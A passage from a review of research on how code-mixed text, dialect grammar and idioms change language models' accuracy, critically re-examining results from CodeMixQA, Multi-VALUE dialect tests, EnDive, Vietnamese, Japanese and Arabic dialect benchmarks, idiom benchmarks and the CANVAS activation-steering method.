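English nouns raised average accuracy in all four languages. The largest gain was Mistral's in Arabic, from 35% to 48%. This fits the suggestion by Khullar and colleagues that familiar English words act as anchors for the rest of a message. The gains may also arise because MMLU's questions were originally in English, so an English noun can restore a technical term that the translation had made less clear.

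Whether mixing reduces accuracy therefore depends on which language the mixed text is compared with. In the table, both kinds of mixed text always score between the two languages, so an Arabic speaker who adds English nouns gets better answers from these models than one who writes only in Arabic, and worse answers than someone who writes only in English. Much of the apparent loss of accuracy could come from the models being less accurate in one of the two languages.

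If mixing did no harm of its own, one might expect mixed questions to score about halfway between the two languages. This is only a rough estimate, since nouns don't make up half of a sentence. For Arabic, the halfway point is 53.5%, and the mixed questions score almost exactly that. For French, it is 57.5%, and the mixed questions score 1 to 2 points lower.

The shortfall is clearer in models that perform well in both languages. Qwen 72B scored 69% in English and 68% in French, but only 65% on English questions with French nouns. Weaker French cannot explain this, because the mixed score is lower than the French score. Mixing itself seems to reduce accuracy, though only by 3 or 4 points in this case.

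### A thousand questions about obscure facts

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* tested 11 models on its own set of mixed-language questions, CodeMixQA. The original questions come from SimpleQA Verified, a test of difficult factual questions with short answers. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 mixed versions of each question, one for each of 12 languages in a single script and four more because four of the languages appear in both native and Latin script.

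The models' average score was 16.9 out of 100 on the English questions and between 14.4 and 14.9 on the mixed ones. The paper reports a drop of about 11% relative to the English score, but in points the drop is only 2 or 3. GPT-4.1, the only closed model in the test, fell from 40.1 to an average of 36.8.

On average, models scored highest on questions with English grammar, which native speakers rated least natural, and lowest on questions with the other language's grammar, which speakers rated most natural. The paper describes this as a trade-off between naturalness and performance, but the averages differ by only half a point, and English grammar gave the best score for just five of the 11 models. The results are therefore weak evidence that natural mixing is harder for models.

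The study also found that models' reasoning traces were in English even when most of the question was in another language. GPT-OSS 120B checked the traces of Qwen3-30B-A3B for mistakes and found more in response to mixed questions than to English ones. The most common were unsupported claims, unjustified conclusions and ambiguous facts.

The judge model also found fewer mistakes in the traces when the Indian-language questions were in Latin letters. Yet Qwen3-30B-A3B scored lower on the romanised questions in Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, and the same in Hindi. The number of mistakes a judge model finds in a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Across all the models, Latin letters had no consistent effect on scores. GPT-4.1's score changed by less than a point in each of the four languages, while GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 19.2 to 11.7 in Marathi.

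### English first, mixed text second

In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Park, Yoon and colleagues tested three models from major developers on 2,879 mixed-language questions from CodeMixQA, covering nine languages. To compare the mixed questions with both of their languages, they also gave each model the English originals and full translations into the other language, produced by a Qwen model.

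| Model | English | Mixed | Other language | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.42 | 20.78 | 9.34 | 18.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.97 | 16.86 | 11.28 | 15.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.59 | 17.71 | 16.05 | 17.82 |

These F1 scores are calculated from the words in each answer, unlike the F1 scores for labels. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model gives. Park and colleagues call all three models closed, although DeepSeek publishes the weights of its model.

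All three did best in English, worse on mixed questions and worst in the other language. Scores on mixed questions were between 1.88 and 7.64 points lower than in English. But every mixed score was close to or above the midpoint between the English and other-language scores, so these results fit the idea that mixed text is about midway in difficulty between the two languages.

The scores for the other language may be too low, though. The prompt required answers in English, and a correct answer in Korean script shares no words with an English reference. Such answers could partly explain Gemini's fall from 28 to 9. Translation errors could also lower these scores, particularly in Toba Batak, an Indonesian language with relatively little text. If the true scores are higher, the halfway points are too, and mixing itself might then lower scores.

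In a separate test of ten open models, Park and colleagues compared mixed-language questions that used English grammar with ones that used the other language's grammar. For example, "Who wrote 오만과 편견?" is an English question with the Korean title of *Pride and Prejudice*, and "누가 Pride and Prejudice를 썼나요?" is the same question in Korean with the English title. The models averaged 14.8 on questions entirely in English, 11.3 on mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 on mixed questions with the other language's grammar and 6.7 on questions entirely in the other language. Three Qwen models instead scored about a point lower on mixed questions with the other language's grammar than on questions entirely in that language. This resembles the result for Qwen 72B with French nouns, and again suggests that mixing itself slightly reduces accuracy.

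In Park and colleagues' test, all ten models did better with English grammar, by an average of 2.6 points, compared with half a point in the original CodeMixQA test. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with English grammar in the original test, scoring 16.4 against 17.7 with the other language's grammar. The disagreement may come from the scoring, because the original test used a language model to judge whether answers were correct, while Park and colleagues counted shared words. A question in Korean grammar is probably more likely to get a Korean answer, which could be judged correct but would score poorly on shared words. This explanation is uncertain because the tests also used different sets of languages.

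### Which language the model leans towards

Park and colleagues propose that a mixed question moves a model's internal processing towards the language that supplies the grammar. If that language is not English, the model moves away from the one in which it answers best. To test this, they averaged the activations of all the tokens in a question and compared the result with the English and other-language versions:

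anchor bias = cos(mixed, English) − cos(mixed, other)

A positive bias means the mixed question is closer to the English version. Even unrelated questions have similarities of 0.79 to 0.98 in these models, so the researchers rescaled the values to correct for this. The average bias in the upper half of the layers was +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. Model and question types with a more positive bias tended to lose less accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49.

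Grammar explains only part of the effect. Questions with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of the tokens compared with 40% in the others. When Park and colleagues kept only questions with 45% to 55% English, the difference in bias fell from 1.30 to 0.38 in one model and from 1.74 to 0.55 in another, so the amount of English seems to account for more than two-thirds of the effect.

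Another experiment rearranged words without translating them. The model still leaned strongly towards English when English words were put in Korean order (+0.65, on a scale where normal English is +1), and towards Korean when Korean words were put in English order (−0.88). The language of the words determines which way the model leans, and their order changes how far. "Anchoring" mostly describes how much of each language a question contains, which is less surprising than an effect of grammar alone.

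### CANVAS, step by step

If leaning away from English causes wrong answers, pushing the model back should correct some of them. Park and colleagues developed a method called CANVAS that does this while the model reads the question. It changes neither the text nor the model's weights:

1. A program labels each token as English, the other language or neutral, such as a number or punctuation.
2. The model reads the question once. In the last 30% of its layers, CANVAS averages the activations of the English tokens. This average, c, is the "canvas". It also averages the activations of the other language's tokens.
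3. CANVAS calculates a score, γ, for which way the question leans. The score is positive if the question as a whole leans towards the English average and negative if it leans the other way.
4. The score sets the strength of the correction, α = 0.45 − 1.5γ, with a minimum of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.75.
5. The model reads the question again. This time CANVAS replaces the activation h of each token in the other language with a blend, (1 − α)h + αc, and the model then answers.

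For a question with γ = −0.1, α is 0.60. Each Korean token's activation in the last layers then becomes a mix of 40% its own activation and 60% the English average. This is less destructive than it sounds because the earlier layers have already processed the Korean words normally.

CANVAS raised the average score of each of the 13 models in the main test, and the gain was statistically significant for 11 of them. The average gain was about 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 for the same kind of correction in a random direction. Gains were usually largest on questions that used the other language's grammar, reaching 3.6 points in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model's overall score on mixed questions rose from 15.8 to 17.5. It scored 21.4 in English, so CANVAS recovered a little under a third of the loss from mixing languages.

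The random correction control shows that the English direction matters, but CANVAS might still help mainly by making English answers more likely. When Park and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer in Korean or Spanish, it still gained 0.4 to 0.5 points with CANVAS, so better matching of the answer language is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But gains this small are weak evidence that anchoring causes most of the loss.

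CANVAS also raised accuracy on PingPong, a collection of mixed-language conversations written by people, with five answer options per question. The average gain in two-language conversations was 2.6 points. In Indonesian-English conversations, accuracy rose from 21.9% to 24.3%, but guessing would give 20%, so the models understood little of them with or without CANVAS. The method requires access to a model's activations, so users of closed chatbots cannot apply it.

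### How much loss comes from unnatural sentences

Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) directly compared careful and careless mixing in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*. They took about 13,900 Romanian sentences from satirical and ordinary news sites and mixed each with English, German, French and Italian by four methods, which produced over 600,000 mixed sentences. Models then had to classify each sentence as satirical or factual.

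One of four methods for creating mixed-language sentences translates half of the words at random. It turned the Romanian for "Everything made of wood, Norwegian quality" into *Everything din wood, quality Norwegian*, which has English words in Romanian order. Another analyses the sentence's grammar and translates a complete part, such as a clause. A third translates key phrases, and the fourth uses a language model to write the mixed sentence.

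Random replacement lowered the models' F1 scores by 2.7 to 18.8 points compared with the Romanian originals, averaging 9.0. The grammar-based method usually lowered them by less than 3 points. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7 points with it, Llama 3.1 8B lost nothing and GPT-6 Luna gained 0.2. Across all four methods, GPT-6 Luna lost 1.1 points and Gemma 4 31B lost 2.1, while the older Gemma 3 27B fell from 49.9 to 37.0.

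A bilingual person would rarely write the randomly mixed sentences. Four annotators who knew Romanian and the other languages reviewed 715 of the mixed sentences and kept fewer than 20% of the random ones. They usually kept more than 60% of the grammar-based and model-written ones. If their judgements are right, most of the 9-point loss comes from sentences that people would be unlikely to send.

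But random replacement also changed more words. For English, an index that rises with the share of words from the second language was 39 for random replacement and 19 for the grammar-based method. A fair comparison would change the same number of words in both. Some of the loss is also specific to detecting satire and would not arise with a question about tablets. Gemma 3 27B called 76% of the factual sentences satirical in plain Romanian and 98% after random replacement, perhaps because it treated the strange wording as a sign of satire.

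Selecting natural sentences did not raise the scores of the better models. On the 391 mixed sentences that the annotators kept, GPT-5 mini scored 59.6, compared with 69.5 on the full mixed test. GPT-6 Astra, tested only on the selected sentences, scored 58.3. Smădu and colleagues suggest that some models respond to patterns in the artificial sentences. A simpler explanation is that the selected sentences come from only 50 Romanian originals, 37 of them satirical, and these may be harder than average. Scores on the 50 originals would help to settle this.

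The other studies suggest that badly placed switches alone do little harm. In the test by Mohamed and colleagues, random replacement lowered scores slightly less than replacing nouns. In CodeMixQA, random switching scored 14.5 and the most natural method 14.4. GPT-5.2 had the whole question when it chose those switches, and native speakers thought they mostly preserved its meaning. The Romanian method translated words in isolation and changed half of them, so its large losses are more likely due to mistranslations and the number of changes than to the position of the switches. For sentences that people might really write, the losses in these tests are mostly a few points compared with English or the original language, although some models lose much more.

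## Dialect forms

A reader can misunderstand a message written in one language, with standard spelling and script, if its grammar or vocabulary belongs to a dialect. Many dialect features cause no confusion. Anyone who reads *She studying* will supply the missing "is", and a language model probably will too. A feature is risky when it carries information the answer depends on, or when it means something else in the standard variety.

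### Features that can change an answer

Verb forms can show whether something is still going on. In African American English, *She been married*, with stress on *been*, means that she has been married for a long time and still is. A reader of standard English may take it to mean that she used to be married, and writing doesn't show the stress that would prevent the mistake. If the next sentence is *Can she file her taxes as single?*, the two readings can lead to opposite answers.

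Double negatives can also be misread. In many dialects of English, a second negative doesn't cancel the first, so *I ain't take nothing for the pain* means "I didn't take anything for the pain". A reader who applies the rule that two negatives make a positive will conclude that the writer did take something. A chatbot that makes this mistake might warn the writer not to take a second painkiller so soon.

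Familiar words with a different local meaning are harder to notice than unfamiliar words. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants, meaning underwear, and gets trousers. In central Vietnam *răng* means "why", but in standard Vietnamese it means "tooth", so *Răng không ăn?* ("Why aren't you eating?") can look like a question about teeth. Jawad and colleagues found that dialect words in Bangla caused more mistranslations than changes of sound did.

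Singapore English, like many languages of the region, often leaves out the subject. *Baby vomit already. Can eat medicine or not?* most likely asks whether the baby can take medicine, but a nursing mother could be asking about herself. A chatbot that guesses wrong may recommend an adult dose for a child.

### Six dialects produced by rules

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, measured how much dialect grammar lowers language models' accuracy on three tests. BoolQ has yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science exam questions, and MMLU has questions on 57 subjects from accounting to religion. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in six varieties of English, but the answer options and any supporting passages stayed in standard American English.

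Multi-VALUE applies grammar rules from eWAVE, an atlas of how English grammar varies around the world. One rule turns *She is always studying* into *She always studying*, and the full set of rules for African American English produces *She always be studying*. The program uses uncommon rules more often than speakers do, to make the test harder.

The table shows the average loss in percentage points for three models (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini) on all questions, including those the rules left unchanged. The fifth column counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. The last column is explained below.

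| Variety of English | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | MMLU, first answered correctly | Perplexity, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 94 |
| Appalachian | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 153 |
| Southern | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.2 | 224 |
| African American | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 241 |
| Indian | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 12.1 | 493 |
| Singapore | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 14.2 | 1,196 |

On all the questions, the losses are small. The largest for any single model was 5.6 points, for Mistral on BoolQ in Singapore English.

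GPT-4o mini loses only 0.7 points on MMLU in Chicano English when all 11,672 questions are counted. Pan and colleagues' main results give a misleading loss of 6.1 points, its largest in any dialect, because they compare its score on the 6,772 questions that the Chicano rules changed with its standard English score on all 11,672. Since the loss is so much smaller on the full set, the changed questions were evidently harder to begin with.

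*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text, expressed as the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among at each step. Pan and colleagues calculated it with a separate model trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The SciQ questions had a perplexity of about 47 in standard English. The dialects with the highest perplexity also tended to lose the most accuracy, but perplexity was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Perplexity was 25 times as high in Singapore English as in standard English, but the models lost 2 points of accuracy. Some of the increase may come from the rules producing sentences that no Singaporean would write.

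### Why counting only lost answers overstates the loss

Pan and colleagues give more weight to the losses among questions that a model first answered correctly in standard English, arguing that these show most clearly where a model can answer in standard English but not in dialect. They report losses of 7 to 20 points on MMLU for African American and Singapore English, though their detailed results range from 7.7 to 21.6. However, some correct answers on a multiple-choice test come from luck, so a model that then gets the same question wrong in dialect may not have known the answer in standard English either.

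Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40. It gets about 10 of the guesses right and scores 70%. Now it receives the same questions in dialect and understands them equally well, but the new wording makes it guess afresh. It still knows the 60 answers, but it repeats only a quarter of its 10 lucky guesses:

(60 + 10 × 0.25) / 70 = 0.893

The model repeats 89.3% of its correct answers, so it appears to lose 10.7 points even though its ability has not declined. It also correctly answers 7.5 of the 30 questions it first guessed wrong, which keeps its overall score at 70%. The measure leaves out those gains because it excludes every question the model first got wrong.

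Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singapore English, but its accuracy fell by 21.6 points on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. It lost about 855 correct answers in Singapore English and must have gained about as many on other questions. GPT-4o mini lost about 930 and gained about 600, so its accuracy fell by 2.8 points overall, compared with 11.2 points on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English.

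If models guessed afresh each time a question was reworded, one with Gemma's score would lose about 48% of its correct answers, so it must often favour the same option whatever the wording. Researchers could estimate how many of the changes are due to dialect by also rewording the questions in standard English and counting how many answers change then. Pan and colleagues did not include this control.

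The problem also affects their explanation of which grammar matters. They report that three features each account for at least 45% of the loss on questions where they can occur: *it* for "there", a missing "is" or "are" before a noun, and *y'all*. This calculation again uses only questions first answered correctly. Almost any edit could change an answer the model was unsure of, so a single rule may seem to explain much of the loss even if the model understands it. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini changed its answer from no to yes when *can you drive with a beer in texas* became *can y'all drive with a beer in texas*, though it is very unlikely to have read *y'all* as giving permission.

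A test of three Singapore English rules supports this interpretation. Among questions first answered correctly, the losses from each rule applied alone added up to 8.25 points, but the loss from all three together was only 5.77, as one would expect if each rule upset many of the same shaky answers. Across all questions, the separate losses added up to 1.21 points and the combined loss was 2.00. Several unfamiliar features in one sentence may therefore reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, although the differences are small.

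Replacing *there* with *it*, as in *How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?*, seems to cause real losses. The change lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on the questions it affected, compared with 1.3 for *y'all* and 1.0 for the missing verb. A reader of standard English will look for something that *it* refers to and find nothing.

### Tests in which dialect scored higher

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o instead of rules to rewrite questions from 12 tests of language, logic, mathematics and programming in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singapore English. The researchers gave the model three example sentences per dialect as a guide, then removed rewrites that were too similar to the original. Native speakers rated a sample of the rest for meaning, fluency and formality, and the average scores were above 6 out of 7.

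Gupta and colleagues conclude that models consistently do worse on dialect, but their results contain many exceptions. Llama 3 8B judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 81.4% of the time in African American English and 76.7% in standard English. When GPT-4o mini reasoned in steps, it solved 92.1% of the maths problems in Indian English and 89.6% in standard English. On HumanEval, one of the two programming tests, GPT-4o solved every problem in Indian English and 94% in standard English. That last result is less impressive than it looks because the filter had removed 85% of the rewritten problems, leaving only 25.

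The reported losses are hard to trust for another reason. On eight of the 12 tests, the standard English scores listed alongside the African American English results differ by no more than 0.05 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Two separately developed models are very unlikely to agree so closely on so many tests, especially when their dialect scores are often far apart. GPT-4o mini's maths results are also inconsistent. It scored about 90% in both standard English and African American English when instructed to reason in steps, but 88.9% and 35.5% respectively without that instruction. Dialect cannot explain a 53-point gap if the model can score about 90% in African American English, so the two versions of the test probably ran under different conditions.

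Llama's scores without step-by-step reasoning don't show these signs. Its average loss over the 11 tests other than HumanEval ranged from 1.3 points in Indian English to 3.5 in Jamaican English. Even these figures are rough estimates, because they compare the filtered dialect questions with the complete standard set.

### Vietnamese by region and task

For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), native speakers or long-term residents of six regions each rewrote 400 items from standard Vietnamese, which is based on the northern variety, into the local dialect. The items covered four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding an answer in a passage, and recognising the emotion in a social media post. The table shows the average loss in points for ten models. A minus sign means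 the models did better in dialect.

| Region | Multiple choice | Inference | Finding an answer | Emotion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Thanh Hoa | 3.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 3.3 | 1.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 2.1 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| South | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

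The average loss was 2.8 points, but it varied widely between regions. Someone from Hue who asks about a passage could get noticeably worse answers, while someone from Hanoi would notice no difference. The loss was largest when the model had to find an answer in a passage, probably because only the question is in dialect, so the model has to connect a central Vietnamese word in the question with a standard word in the passage. In the multiple-choice task, the answer options are in dialect too, but a model can often rule out some of them.

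Nine of the ten models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point on average, and it scored 3 points higher at finding answers in the dialect of Nghe An and Ha Tinh than in standard Vietnamese. Each task has only 100 items, so a difference of a few points for one model may be due to chance.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from rewrites that changed a question's meaning, since a model can understand the changed question and still answer it differently. Reviewers judged that 72% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning, 21% partly and 6.5% not at all. Tran and colleagues also selected items containing words likely to differ between dialects, so everyday messages would probably cause smaller losses.

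### Japanese and Arabic

*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English. The test sentences were standard Japanese sentences that speakers had put into their own dialect. The researchers chose translation because a model can reply politely to a sentence it only partly understands, but must interpret the whole sentence to translate it.

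When four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters translated written Japanese into English, their BLEU scores were 27 to 33 for standard Japanese and 20 to 27 for dialect, with each model losing 4 to 8 points. The models did especially badly on the Tsugaru and Akita dialects, from the north of Japan's main island, and on the Morokata dialect. Mizumoto and colleagues suggest that these dialects use many expressions that are rare in standard Japanese. The reference translations came from GPT-4o, so the scores measure how closely each model's English matched GPT-4o's.

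Mizumoto and colleagues summarise each result as a ratio, the score on dialect divided by the score on standard Japanese. For written input, the ratios were between 0.73 and 0.86. A ratio allows comparisons between models of different strength, but it can improve while the translations get worse. On one set of sentences, the Japanese model LLM-jp scored 23 on dialect text and only 16 on dialect speech. Its ratio still rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78, because its score on standard Japanese fell even further.

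In Arabic, the strongest models do not lose accuracy on dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) tested models on 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 countries, both in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and in the local dialect. A language model drafted the standard versions, and native speakers revised them and translated them into dialect. The models being tested had to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options.

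| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| SILMA-9B | 78.3 | 71.6 |
| Hala-9B | 77.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.4 | 35.4 |

GPT-5 and Gemini answered equally well in both varieties, while SILMA-9B, a model built for Arabic, lost almost 7 points. Qwen3 8B lost nothing because it scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The conversations average six turns, so a model can miss a dialect word and still understand the conversation. GPT-5's result therefore doesn't rule out mistakes on a one-line message whose meaning depends on a dialect word.

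### Identifying a dialect and understanding it

Oh and colleagues tested whether models can identify national varieties of English. They generated conversations in nine varieties, using vocabulary, spelling and grammar that native linguists had checked, and asked 17 models to choose the variety from a list. The best models were right about 70% of the time. None reached 40% on Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified 33% of the Canadian conversations correctly and labelled 31% as American, while Qwen3-235B identified 15% and labelled 69% as American.

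Oh and colleagues conclude from this that a model that can't tell whether someone is using Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English cannot reliably understand the request. They treat identifying the dialect as an early step, and suggest that failing at it may cause the losses that other researchers have measured. But they did not test whether the models understood the conversations they mislabelled, and there are good reasons to doubt that identification and understanding are connected in this way.

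A model can misidentify a dialect and still understand it. Canadian English shares nearly all its vocabulary and grammar with American English, so models confuse the two, but for the same reason the confusion rarely matters. A model that mistakes *What colour should I paint my kitchen?* for American or British English can still answer it. Knowing the dialect helps when a word's meaning varies by place, as with *pants*, but most sentences contain no such word. Conversely, a model may recognise Irish English from the pronoun *ye* without knowing that a *hot press* is a linen cupboard.

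The Arabic results are also evidence against a close connection, at least between understanding a dialect and writing it. When Al Kautsar and colleagues asked GPT-5 to continue conversations in a particular country's dialect, an automatic language identifier recognised the requested dialect in only 45% of its replies. Yet it chose the right reply to almost 95% of the dialect conversations. Identifiers sometimes confuse neighbouring dialects, so the 45% may be too low, but GPT-5 evidently understands dialects better than it writes them.

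A direct test would have each model name the dialect of a message and answer a question that depends on the message's meaning. If the model answered equally well whether or not it had named the dialect correctly, misidentifying the dialect would not be the cause of the losses in accuracy.

### Dialect from programs and from speakers

The method used to produce dialect text affects what a test measures. One of Gupta and colleagues' maths problems is about a man who buys soda at $0.25 an ounce. Multi-VALUE's Indian English version includes the words *had brought $2 him and leaves $0.50*, which omit so much that an Indian reader would struggle with them too. GPT-4o's version is fluent but changes dollars to rupees and cents to paise. The answer stays the same here, but currency is not a feature of dialect, and changing it could alter the answer to a question about prices.

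The native linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues thought that text produced directly from the rules of the eWAVE atlas was exaggerated and often old-fashioned. Their ratings of how common each feature was matched the atlas only 34% of the time. An earlier program that combined the atlas with a language model had made an Irish speaker say *thou*. More seriously, an example in the program's instructions changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum". A model that follows this example will delete dates from questions, and a wrong answer may then be due to the missing date rather than the dialect.

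Tests that use rule-generated dialect can be too hard because the text is unnatural, but also too easy because the rules leave out features of real writing. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which models lost more accuracy on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's version. Multi-VALUE's rules change only grammar, while people also use local words, informal spelling and expressions that no grammar atlas lists.

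Text written by dialect speakers is better evidence, but in the Vietnamese, Japanese and Arabic tests the speakers reworded standard sentences. Al Kautsar and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dialect conversations still follow the sentence structure of the standard versions. Someone from Hue writing to a chatbot has no standard sentence to reword. They may use more dialect than the volunteers did, or less if they are used to writing formally to strangers.

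## Idioms

Unlike misspelt words or unknown dialect words, idioms usually consist of common words in their normal spelling, so a model can recognise every word and still miss the meaning. *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (2026) explains that this meaning depends on convention and culture.

### From the words to the meaning

To understand *mai pet se hu* ("I am pregnant") in the constructed message about swollen feet, a model has to do three things:

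- Notice that *pet se* with a form of *hona* ("to be") may be a fixed expression. "I am from the stomach" makes little sense, and a woman with a stomach ache would more likely write *pet me dard hai*, "there is pain in my stomach".
- Choose between the literal and the figurative reading. In *pet se awaz aa rahi hai*, "a sound is coming from my stomach", the same two words have their ordinary meaning.
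- Retrieve the conventional meaning. Nothing in the words for "stomach" and "from" shows that the expression is about pregnancy and not hunger or indigestion.

A model may not take these steps in order, but it can fail at any of them. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models can tell figurative from literal use and whether they can interpret the idiom.

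A chatbot that reads the idiom literally misses that the woman is pregnant, so it has no reason to ask how far along she is, or whether she has headaches or blurred vision, which are other possible signs of pre-eclampsia. It might also suggest ibuprofen, which doctors generally advise against in later pregnancy. A model that always read *pet se* figuratively would instead treat someone with a rumbling stomach as pregnant.

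### The same phrase used both ways

Strong models now make this opposite mistake more often. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Native speakers wrote a sentence using each idiom figuratively and, for about 80% of the idioms, another using it literally. They also revised short dialogues drafted by GPT-5. The models had to choose the phrase's meaning from four options: its figurative meaning, its literal meaning, a wrong figurative meaning and a wrong literal one.

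The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. "High" stands for the languages with a lot of digital text (Chinese, Japanese and Russian), "middle" for Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, and "low" for the other 12 languages and dialects.

| Model | Figurative, high | Literal, high | Figurative, middle | Literal, middle | Figurative, low | Literal, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
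| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 | 35.2 | 97.2 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 40.2 | 99.2 | 72.1 | 94.8 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.9 | 43.8 | 96.2 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4 | 67.0 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 60.1 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini almost always interpreted figurative uses in the high group correctly but got most of the literal ones wrong. Mixtral did better on literal uses, probably because it had learned fewer idioms. It recognised only 36% of figurative uses in the low group, so its literal scores are weak evidence that it made more use of context.

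The wording of the question may have encouraged figurative answers, because "What does the phrase mean?" can sound like a request for a dictionary definition, whatever the sentence before it. Native speakers were not misled, however. They averaged 94% on a 10% sample of the idioms in nine languages, compared with 81% for the better of GPT-5.2 and Gemini in each language. Many of the sampled uses were literal, so nobody could have scored 94% by always choosing the figurative meaning.

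The very low literal scores in the high group are less certain. Nearly half of that group's test items are Chinese, and there was no human comparison for Chinese, which has many idioms that people seldom use literally. Almheiri and colleagues also wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so the literal option did not always match the separate sentence, especially in Japanese.

### Recalled definitions or reasoning from context

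A model may choose the right meaning because it has memorised the idiom or because it has worked out the meaning from the rest of the message. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two using 64,660 idioms in six languages. Four models had to pick each idiom's meaning from five options. Each question appeared three times with the options in a different order, and an answer counted only if the model was right every time.

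One test identified the idioms a model had memorised by removing the last word, as in "every cloud has a silver ...", and having the model supply it. A separate test compared accuracy with and without an example sentence. The table shows GPT-4o's percentage of correct meanings in both tests. Arabic, the sixth language, had no example sentences.

| Language | Last word known | Last word not known | No sentence | With a sentence |
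|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| German | 92.2 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| Chinese | 93.4 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Korean | 83.3 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 92.4 |
| Turkish | 85.9 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 90.7 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with context and reasoning. The results fit that view, but neither test cleanly separates memory from the use of context and reasoning. A model that can supply an idiom's last word has learned its wording, but not necessarily its meaning. GPT-4o completed only 26% of the Korean idioms suitable for the completion test, yet it chose the right meaning for 73% of the full Korean set. It had probably learned many meanings without learning the exact wording.

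The example sentences raised accuracy by 16 points in Korean and 19 in Turkish, and by much less in languages where GPT-4o already got most of the idioms right without them. Some of the gain may come from reasoning, but a sentence can also help the model retrieve a memorised meaning, particularly if it comes from a dictionary that was in the training text. A sentence can also rule out wrong options even without the idiom. Kim and colleagues could have checked for this by deleting the idiom from each sentence and measuring how often the model still chose the right meaning.

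Almheiri and colleagues' results suggest that strong models mostly recall the meanings of figurative idioms. Without context, Gemini chose the right figurative meaning for 95% of the idioms and GPT-5.2 for 89%. With a sentence or dialogue as context, they were right on 96% and 91% of figurative uses. The comparison is not exact, because the version without context told the models to look for a figurative meaning. Both models also scored above 96% on a test the study calls "reasoning", but it gave them the idiom's English definition along with the context, so they only had to match that definition to one of the options.

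Literal uses of idioms better distinguish reasoning from recall, because the memorised definition is wrong and the model must rely on context. Even the strongest models often fail to do so. The test would be more convincing if it included only idioms whose figurative meaning the model had already given correctly. A correct answer on a literal use would then show that the model had set aside a meaning it knew. In the current test, Mixtral may have answered correctly because it did not know the idiom.

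### Regional idioms against standard ones

A model may interpret a language's standard idioms correctly but not its regional ones. In Quebec, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire", means "brace yourself". A speaker in France might say *attache ta ceinture*, "fasten your seat belt". *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 111 models on 4,633 Quebec expressions and 4,938 standard French ones. Each expression came with ten possible definitions, including nine incorrect ones written by a language model.

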